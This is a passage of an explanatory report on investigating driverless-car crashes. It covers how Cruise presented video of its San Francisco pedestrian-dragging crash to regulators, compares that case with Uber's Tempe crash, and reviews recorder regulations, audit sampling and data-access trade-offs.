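Cruise had a 14-second video within minutes of the crash. It showed the Nissan throwing the pedestrian into the Cruise car's path but ended before the pullover. A 45-second video with nine camera views, which showed the pullover, was ready at 2:14 a.m. Nobody noticed it then, because Cruise's system alerted staff only at 6:28 a.m., after uploading all the car's data.

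In the meantime, Cruise's director of systems integrity had deduced from a computerised recording that the car might have moved one or two car lengths with the pedestrian underneath. The car generates this recording for the remote assistance team within seconds of a collision, and it shows the car's direction and path along with other technical data. The director posted his conclusion at 3:45 a.m. in a chat channel with 77 employees. The plotted path showed movement that had been cut off in the only camera video then in use.

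By 2:23 a.m., Cruise's incident database also contained photographs taken by a contractor at the scene, which showed a trail of blood and how far the car had travelled. More than 100 employees opened the database from 5:11 a.m. onwards, but Quinn Emanuel could not find out whether any of them had looked at the photographs.

Staff had also started choosing what to show other people. One executive asked for a Webviz clip that would end as the pedestrian landed in front of the Cruise car. The chief executive cut another clip to four seconds of footage from a single camera, showing only the Nissan hitting her. Neither clip contained anything false, but someone who saw only the shorter one would not have known that the Cruise car hit her too. Quinn Emanuel concluded that staff probably did not show either clip to regulators.

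Journalists saw a slowed-down, 21-second version of the first video that ended at the point of impact. Cruise kept showing it well into the afternoon of 3 October, after senior managers had learned about the dragging, and kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian.

### Does the video speak for itself?

Cruise briefed several groups of officials on 3 October. Its staff planned to play the 45-second video and wait for questions, because they believed "the video speaks for itself".

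The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, had asked beforehand how the car had moved before and after the impact, what path the software had predicted for the pedestrian, and whether the software or a remote assistant could tell that she was trapped. Camera footage could help answer the first question but could not show the predicted path.

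The director of systems integrity played the video from his home computer, and it kept freezing or going blank. At least two participants recalled that he paused it after the first impact to answer questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the pullover. Two regulators said at the end that the video was worth a thousand words, but they had not seen the part in which the car dragged the pedestrian.

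A remark made while the meeting was discussing the rescue may have made the gap worse. Someone said that the last thing anyone would want was to move the car with a pedestrian underneath. Participants disagree about whether the director or a regulator said it first, but no one from Cruise added that this had happened. NHTSA received the complete video that afternoon.

The next briefing, for the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), led to a dispute about what officials had seen. The DMV said the footage ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff who attended recalled playing the full video, though they also remembered connection problems. One employee agreed with the DMV. Cruise's security analysts examined the director's computer but could not establish which video he had played. Even if the video played to the end, some officials may have looked away in shock after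 seeing the Nissan hit the pedestrian.

Only one briefing that day had no technical problems. Officials from San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department watched the full video as many as six times. A fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and someone else asked whether the woman was underneath it. Cruise's staff said yes to both. Seeing the full video play smoothly several times had allowed the officials to discover that the car moved with the woman underneath it.

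A Cruise employee watching the video for the first time at that meeting immediately noticed the car moving again but did not see the dragging. A Cruise vice-president had the same experience at an earlier briefing for the mayor's office. Quinn Emanuel identifies the dragging in only one of the video's nine panes, from a camera on the left, so viewers watching the collision from the front could easily have missed it.

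A simpler display, such as a plot of the car's speed, would have made the second movement hard to overlook. The speed drops to zero, rises to 7.7 mph and returns to zero. Cruise's engineers had prepared a graph of the car's motion, with numbered events, and showed it to managers at 12:05 p.m., just after the DMV briefing. A speed plot doesn't show a person, so officials would also have needed the left-side camera view next to it and a plain statement that the pedestrian was under the car.

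On 13 October, Cruise showed the DMV a new video, about nine minutes long, that covered the minute before the crash and the rescue afterwards. It had six camera views but left out the low front cameras, which had recorded the impact and the pullover most clearly. An official asked where the nine-camera version was, and Cruise uploaded it that day. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, it said, the company had failed to disclose the pullover.

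Quinn Emanuel called Cruise's reliance on the video "fundamentally flawed". It found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, and attributed the failure to poor leadership and mistakes of judgement. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but it did not interview the officials. Cruise accepted the conclusions. But Smith is harsher about how Cruise dealt with the public, arguing that it misled people and that at some point this became intentional.

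Even if the video had been shown perfectly, it could not have explained why the car moved. The software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and the map had mislabelled the lane edge, and no camera recorded either error.

### Who held the data and who chose the view

| | Tempe | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the software's log | Uber | Cruise |
| Who chose what officials saw | NTSB asked for a playback and selected the outputs for its timeline | Cruise chose the video for the first briefings |
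| Who reconstructed the crash | A federal agency, with one representative each from Uber and Volvo in the automation group | A consultancy hired by Cruise |
| What the public can read | The main changes of class and predicted path, with times | A timeline and a list of causes, with much of the supporting data blacked out |

In both cases, the developer held the crucial data and its staff knew best how to interpret them. The cases differ mainly in who decided what to extract and publish. Because NTSB published the sequence of classes and forecasts, readers can question its explanation. For example, they can see that the software kept the bicycle label for a full second and still made a wrong forecast. Exponent's readers cannot examine the faulty track in the same way.

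The NTSB's timeline still depends on Uber's records. Volvo's control modules had stored much of the same information about the vehicle's motion, and the investigators confirmed that the two sources agreed, which is good evidence that Uber's speeds and timings were right. But Volvo's modules did not record how Uber's software had classified the pedestrian or what paths it had predicted, so the investigators could not use them to check those outputs.

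Outsiders in San Francisco had one independent way to check Cruise's account. A Cruise engineer warned colleagues the morning after the crash that people could compare video from before the impact with social media footage of where the car ended up, and use landmarks to tell that it had moved forward with the pedestrian underneath. Outsiders still needed Cruise's data to learn that the software had recorded a side impact.

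## What regulators and auditors can demand to see

In both Tempe and San Francisco, the developer held the data that investigators needed. Whether outsiders can inspect such data depends on what the law requires the vehicle to record, what the company must report, what an authority can compel it to hand over, and whether anyone outside the company can interpret the data. A rule that covers one of these often doesn't cover the others.

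### Why a duty to record is not a right to see

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets conditions for approving driverless vehicles in the European Union. It deals with all four matters, and each provision has a gap:

| | What the regulation provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The vehicle stores 17 kinds of event | Other EU and national laws decide who may see them |
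| Reporting | The manufacturer notifies authorities of serious collisions without delay and files a yearly report | The yearly figures are expected to be totals per hour or kilometre, not logs |
| Compelling | Authorities may request the data behind a report | The company can't hand over what the vehicle never stored |
| Interpreting | The manufacturer explains how to access the recorder | These instructions don't cover the developer's full log |

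Regulators also depend on the company to write a complete report. Cruise reported its San Francisco collision to NHTSA without mentioning that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

Interpretation is the easiest of the four to overlook. The EU regulation requires assessors to be competent in two safety standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, and ISO/PAS 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as a missed detection. An assessor can know both standards well and still be unable to tell whether a track ended because a pedestrian left the scene or because the tracker lost her.

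### Three recorders and one pedestrian

Suppose a driverless vehicle hits a pedestrian at 15 m/s, and an investigator asks whether the system detected the pedestrian and what path it predicted they would take.

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of speed, braking, seat-belt and airbag data around a crash. UN Regulation 160, which the EU's legal database EUR-Lex publishes, keeps the vehicle's identification number, the location, the date and the time out of this record. The recorder may not even store the collision. One of its triggers is a change in speed of more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. If a 2,000 kg vehicle hits a 75 kg pedestrian and carries her along, the impact slows it by only:

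15 × 75 / (2,000 + 75) ≈ 0.54 m/s, or about 2 km/h

An airbag deploying or a bonnet springing up to protect pedestrians can also trigger the recorder, but not every collision sets these off. A UN working group is revising the rules, including those for collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. According to summaries of its meetings on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the group chose ten samples a second over two, despite industry's objections to the burden. At 15 m/s, that reduces the distance the car travels between samples from 7.5 metres to 1.5. Neither rate helps answer the investigator's question, because the samples describe the vehicle and not what its software detected.

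A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records what the driving system did. The European Commission's list of events to record includes activation, deactivation, requests to a remote operator, the start and end of emergency operation, detected collisions and failures. Each entry has a date, a time, a GPS position and, where appropriate, a reason. The software version must also be identifiable. The vehicle has to keep most lane-change entries only if they fall within the 30 seconds before an event such as a collision.

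| Field | Crash recorder | EU recorder for automated driving | Full engineering log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and braking before impact | Yes | No | Yes |
| Whether the software was driving | No | Yes | Yes |
| Date and position | No | Yes | Yes |
| Software version | No | Yes | If the developer stores it |
| Camera images | No | No | If the developer stores them |
| Detected objects | No | No | Yes |
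| Predicted paths | No | No | If the developer stores them |
| **Did the system detect the pedestrian?** | Cannot tell | Sometimes a hint | Usually answers this |
| **What path did it predict?** | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Usually answers this |

For the collision, the EU recorder might contain these entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | System activated |
| 14:21:36 | Emergency operation started |
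| 14:21:37 | Collision detected |

The investigator learns that the software was driving and that it reacted shortly before the impact. But a late detection, a wrong forecast or a slow planner could have produced the same entries. The timestamps need only be accurate to within one second, during which the vehicle travels 15 metres. If the software had failed to detect her or the collision, the second and third lines might be missing.

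The purpose of a DSSAD partly explains this. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, UN officials agreed that its main aims are to monitor safety and to identify when the automated system was in control. They accepted that people could also use the data to settle liability, but did not make that the primary goal. A recorder with those aims needs to show that the software was driving, which it can do without storing any bounding boxes.

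When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest ones, unless the law requires those to be kept. The EU regulation recommends room for 2,500 timestamps, which it equates to six months of use, or about 14 a day. A busy robotaxi that stored 60 a day would fill the memory in six weeks.

Only the engineering log is likely to contain the answers to both halves of the question, and no EU rule on the recorder requires the developer to keep that log. The log also has the limits described in earlier sections. For example, the predicted path in an end-to-end model may be a side output that did not influence the driving.

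### What the new UN recorder would add

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved two regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls them the first global regulations for such systems. One, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

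Their recorder captures much more than a list of events. The guidance behind it, as summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, calls for continuous data around a trigger such as a collision, including the vehicle's motion and sensor information. In February, the working group approved definitions for "detected objects". In April, it agreed to require images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

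With both records, an investigator could check whether the software had missed a visible pedestrian. But the meeting summaries do not mention predicted paths, so the investigator may still need the developer's log for those.

A 14-second window would have covered the whole sequence in the Tempe crash, where the radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. In the San Francisco crash, it would have included the Nissan's collision and the moment when the Cruise car moved off again, but the images would have ended before the car reached its final position, 8.8 seconds after impact.

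A recording window also needs a trigger. The group left near misses for a second phase of work, and at its March meeting members still wanted to clarify what the term means and how recording such events would improve safety. For trucks and buses, the choice of trigger is also disputed. *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), from the vehicle manufacturers' and suppliers' associations OICA and CLEPA, argues that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger because it would fill the memory with events that aren't crashes. The paper may be right about storage, but a collision trigger would miss a hard stop just short of a pedestrian.

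### The rules in December 2026

| Rules | Status | What the vehicle must store |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, for systems that drive on motorways and can hand back to a driver | In force in countries that apply it | Events such as activation, requests to take over, driver overrides, emergency manoeuvres and collisions |
| UN Regulation 185 | Not yet in force | Events, plus images and other data around a trigger |
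| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended in March 2026 | 17 kinds of event |
| Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed; the government has aimed for the full scheme to start in the second half of 2027 | Left to detailed rules |
| China's GB 44497-2024 | Mandatory for new vehicle types since January 2026 | Events, plus continuous data around a collision |
| NHTSA's Standing General Order | First issued in 2021; NHTSA sought renewed clearance for its reporting requirements in 2026 | Nothing; it requires reports |
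| California's Vehicle Code | In force | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision |

The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July. It takes effect unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027. The Global Technical Regulation does not apply directly to vehicles. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of it, but can decline by giving its reasons in writing. Regulation 157 keeps its own, simpler recorder. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Sweden has asked whether to align that recorder with the new one.

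**European Union.** *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) revised some definitions and added requirements for automated parking. It also made it possible to approve vehicles with automated parking in unlimited numbers, while other driverless types remain limited to 1,500 registrations a year. It did not change the list of recorded events. More of these vehicles may therefore reach the road with recorders that cannot show what the vehicles detected.

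**Great Britain.** The Automated Vehicles Act makes it an offence for a company to withhold safety information or give false information in certain circumstances. It also creates inspectors who can demand evidence after an incident. Like air-crash investigators, they try to find out what happened and reduce future risks, not to assign blame. Their power to demand evidence is of little use after a near miss if the vehicle kept no data about it. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the transport consultancy TRL, describes the unsolved problem as choosing a set of data that explains near misses and emergency manoeuvres as well as collisions.

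China's recorder standard is separate from but related to the UN rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that at a UN meeting in January, China's representative described national rules on automated driving that build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions.

**United States.** Under the version of the Standing General Order that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA says its latest changes reduce the reporting burden and focus on safety-critical information. NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold the written account of the crash. Separately from the order, NHTSA can demand documents and data when it investigates a possible defect.

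California's rule has the opposite gap from the EU's. It requires companies that offer driverless vehicles to the public to preserve sensor data for three years after a collision, but it does not mention detections or forecasts. An investigator could use the sensor data to check whether a pedestrian was visible to the sensors, but would need the developer's log or a re-run of the same software version to find out whether the software detected the pedestrian and what movement it predicted. California also requires collision reports within ten days, and since July 2026 police there have been able to issue notices when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic law.

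### How an audit uses visual evidence

Under the new UN rules, how a company presents its evidence matters more. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan's representative told the UN forum that the rules rely more on safety management, in-service monitoring and the safety case than on strict tests with pass marks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the Global Technical Regulation sets no numerical performance requirements. For example, the regulation requires the system to detect and respond to relevant objects, and leaves the manufacturer to show that it does.

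Test driving can't by itself show that a self-driving system is safe enough before approval. The European Commission suggests developers could aim for no more than one death per ten million hours of operation. By the same calculation as for deaths per mile, showing this would take about 30 million hours without a death, or more than three years for a thousand vehicles driving day and night. So the safety case has to combine tests, simulations and analysis, and an auditor has to judge whether they support the safety claim.

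Suppose an auditor is checking the claim that the vehicle yields to pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. In one of the EU's track tests, a dummy pedestrian crosses the lane at 5 km/h, and the vehicle must avoid it at speeds up to 60 km/h. To rule out a lucky stop, the auditor should ask for the log, check that the software was tracking the dummy before the vehicle began to brake, and look at its predicted path.

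The track test is also a rare chance to check the recorder itself, because witnesses know what happened. The EU approval certificate has an entry for the recorded data that the authority verified after the tests. If the recorder fails to log an emergency stop that everyone saw, a missing record after a real crash is little evidence that the car didn't make one.

The regulation also requires auditors to feed in signals that imitate a fault in any individual unit and check how the system reacts. In a modular stack, they could stop the detector's output for half a second and see whether the vehicle slows down. The manufacturer must list every input to the system and describe how each one affects its behaviour. This is reasonable for a planner that reads a list of objects. For an end-to-end model, the manufacturer could correctly say that the camera images affect the path, but this would tell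 an auditor almost nothing. To learn how they affect it, the auditor would need the kind of alteration tests described earlier.

**Who picks the clips matters more than how many there are.** Suppose the vehicle fails to yield in 2% of 10,000 encounters with pedestrians. That leaves 9,800 good clips, so a manufacturer could fill a presentation with them and every one would be genuine. If the auditor draws encounters at random, the chance of seeing at least one failure is:

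1 − 0.98ⁿ

This is 33% for 20 encounters and 87% for 100, and it first exceeds 95% at 149. To avoid the selection problem described earlier, the auditor should draw encounters from random stretches of driving time, not from the vehicle's own list of detected pedestrians.

The EU regulation relies on "targeted spot checks". An auditor who suspects a weakness, such as trouble detecting children at dusk, will find it faster by checking those cases than by sampling at random. Because these cases weren't chosen at random, the results can't be used to estimate how often the vehicle fails overall.

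**Data integrity** depends partly on whether anyone has changed the file. A developer can compute a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file does, and send it to the authority soon after the drive. The auditor later recomputes the code from the file and compares the two. This works only if someone other than the developer keeps the original code.

A matching hash doesn't show that the file was complete or accurate when it was saved. If a program smooths tracks before saving them, the hash will still match, even though the smoothing may have removed flicker that an auditor needs to see. The EU regulation calls for manufacturers to tell the authority about any processing of the data behind their in-service reports, which would at least alert an auditor that the flicker might be missing.

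**Reproducible views** let a second person obtain the same picture. For a display of the vehicle yielding to a pedestrian, the audit file would need:

- the log and its hash
- the versions of the driving software and the viewer
- the calibration data and the map
- the panel layout, display thresholds and chosen time source
- the start and end times of the clip

The EU regulation already requires the authority to record its test settings so that others can trace and repeat them. The manufacturer must be able to trace each simulation result to its set-up and get the same outcome when it re-runs random models. An auditor can reasonably ask the same of a replay. A screenshot in a slide deck meets none of these conditions, because viewers cannot tell from it which objects a threshold had hidden.

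### Waymo and the school buses

A recent case shows how far an inquiry can get without the software's outputs. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo vehicle driving around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 cases of Waymo vehicles illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year, with footage from the buses' cameras.

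None of this came from a crash recorder, since one triggered by collisions would have stored nothing when a vehicle passed a bus without hitting anyone. The Standing General Order did not require a report either, because it covers only crashes.

In December 2025, NHTSA used its power to compel answers from Waymo, sending it detailed questions about the incidents and the driving software with a January deadline. Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December and reported that it had already updated their software in November. The district continued to report violations after the update, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

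The public could read NHTSA's questions and the recall notice and watch the footage. The footage was strong evidence of what the vehicles did, and because Waymo did not control it, it was also an independent test of whether the repair had worked. But it couldn't show whether the software had failed to recognise a bus, missed the flashing lights, or recognised both and set off too early, and each of these would need a different repair. To tell which had happened, an investigator would need to see the detections and plans recorded in each incident and know whether a remote assistant had given advice.

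### Trade secrets, privacy and cost

Companies object that logs reveal how their software works. A competitor could learn how far away the software recognises different objects and, with enough recordings, train a model to imitate it. This objection is much stronger for thousands of hours of driving than for the ten seconds before a crash. The NTSB's timeline of the Tempe crash listed the software's classes and predicted paths, but did not give anyone enough information to copy the software.

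The EU splits the documents between the authority and the manufacturer. The manufacturer gives the authority a formal package, which the authority keeps for at least ten years after production ends. The manufacturer must keep the more sensitive analysis, also for ten years, and open it to inspection, for instance at its own offices. This protects secrets, but an inspector working there may have to rely on the company's viewer and its engineers' explanations. That makes it difficult to open the same log in a second viewer, or to return to it with new questions after another crash.

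A common data format would make auditors less dependent on the developer's tools. The engineering body SAE International recommends one in its *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), though companies can ignore it. The document points out that without a human driver, the driving system may hold the only first-hand record of a collision. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, guidance on the UN rules says the data should be retrievable through an interface that meets a publicly available standard, whether the company stores the data on the vehicle or elsewhere. An open interface helps investigators extract the data, but they may not understand what a field such as "object state 4" means.

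Disclosing recordings can conflict with privacy. They can show the faces of people who never agreed to be filmed, and a robotaxi's positions can reveal where its passengers live. One response is to remove identifying details. For example, when an investigator reads the EU's driving-system entries together with the crash recorder, the European Commission requires the readout to replace the date and time with the number of seconds before the crash. The investigator loses almost nothing, because the readout still shows the order of events and the time between them.

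Images are harder to protect without damaging the evidence. Blurring a pedestrian's face can hide which way she was looking, and may change the result when a detector is re-run on the image. A list of tracks contains no faces, but it omits anyone the software missed. The best compromise seems to be storing the original images under restricted access and publishing an edited copy, provided that the copy includes a description of the edits.

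The cost objection comes from suppliers. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) warns that rules requiring companies to keep excessive or non-essential data would needlessly raise the cost of cloud storage. How much force this has depends on the data. For the UN's 14-second window, using the same assumptions as in the earlier section on recording:

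| Data for one trigger | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Uncompressed video from one camera | 2.6 GB |
| List of 50 detected objects, ten times a second | 3.5 MB |
| Six predicted paths for each object, with 16 points per path | 5.4 MB |

Video takes up a lot of storage if a sensitive trigger fires 20 times a day, which supports the manufacturers' complaint about sudden deceleration, although compression would reduce the size considerably. The predicted paths would take up only about as much space as a single photograph, so storage is a poor reason to leave them out. An investigator would need them to answer the second half of the question about the pedestrian.
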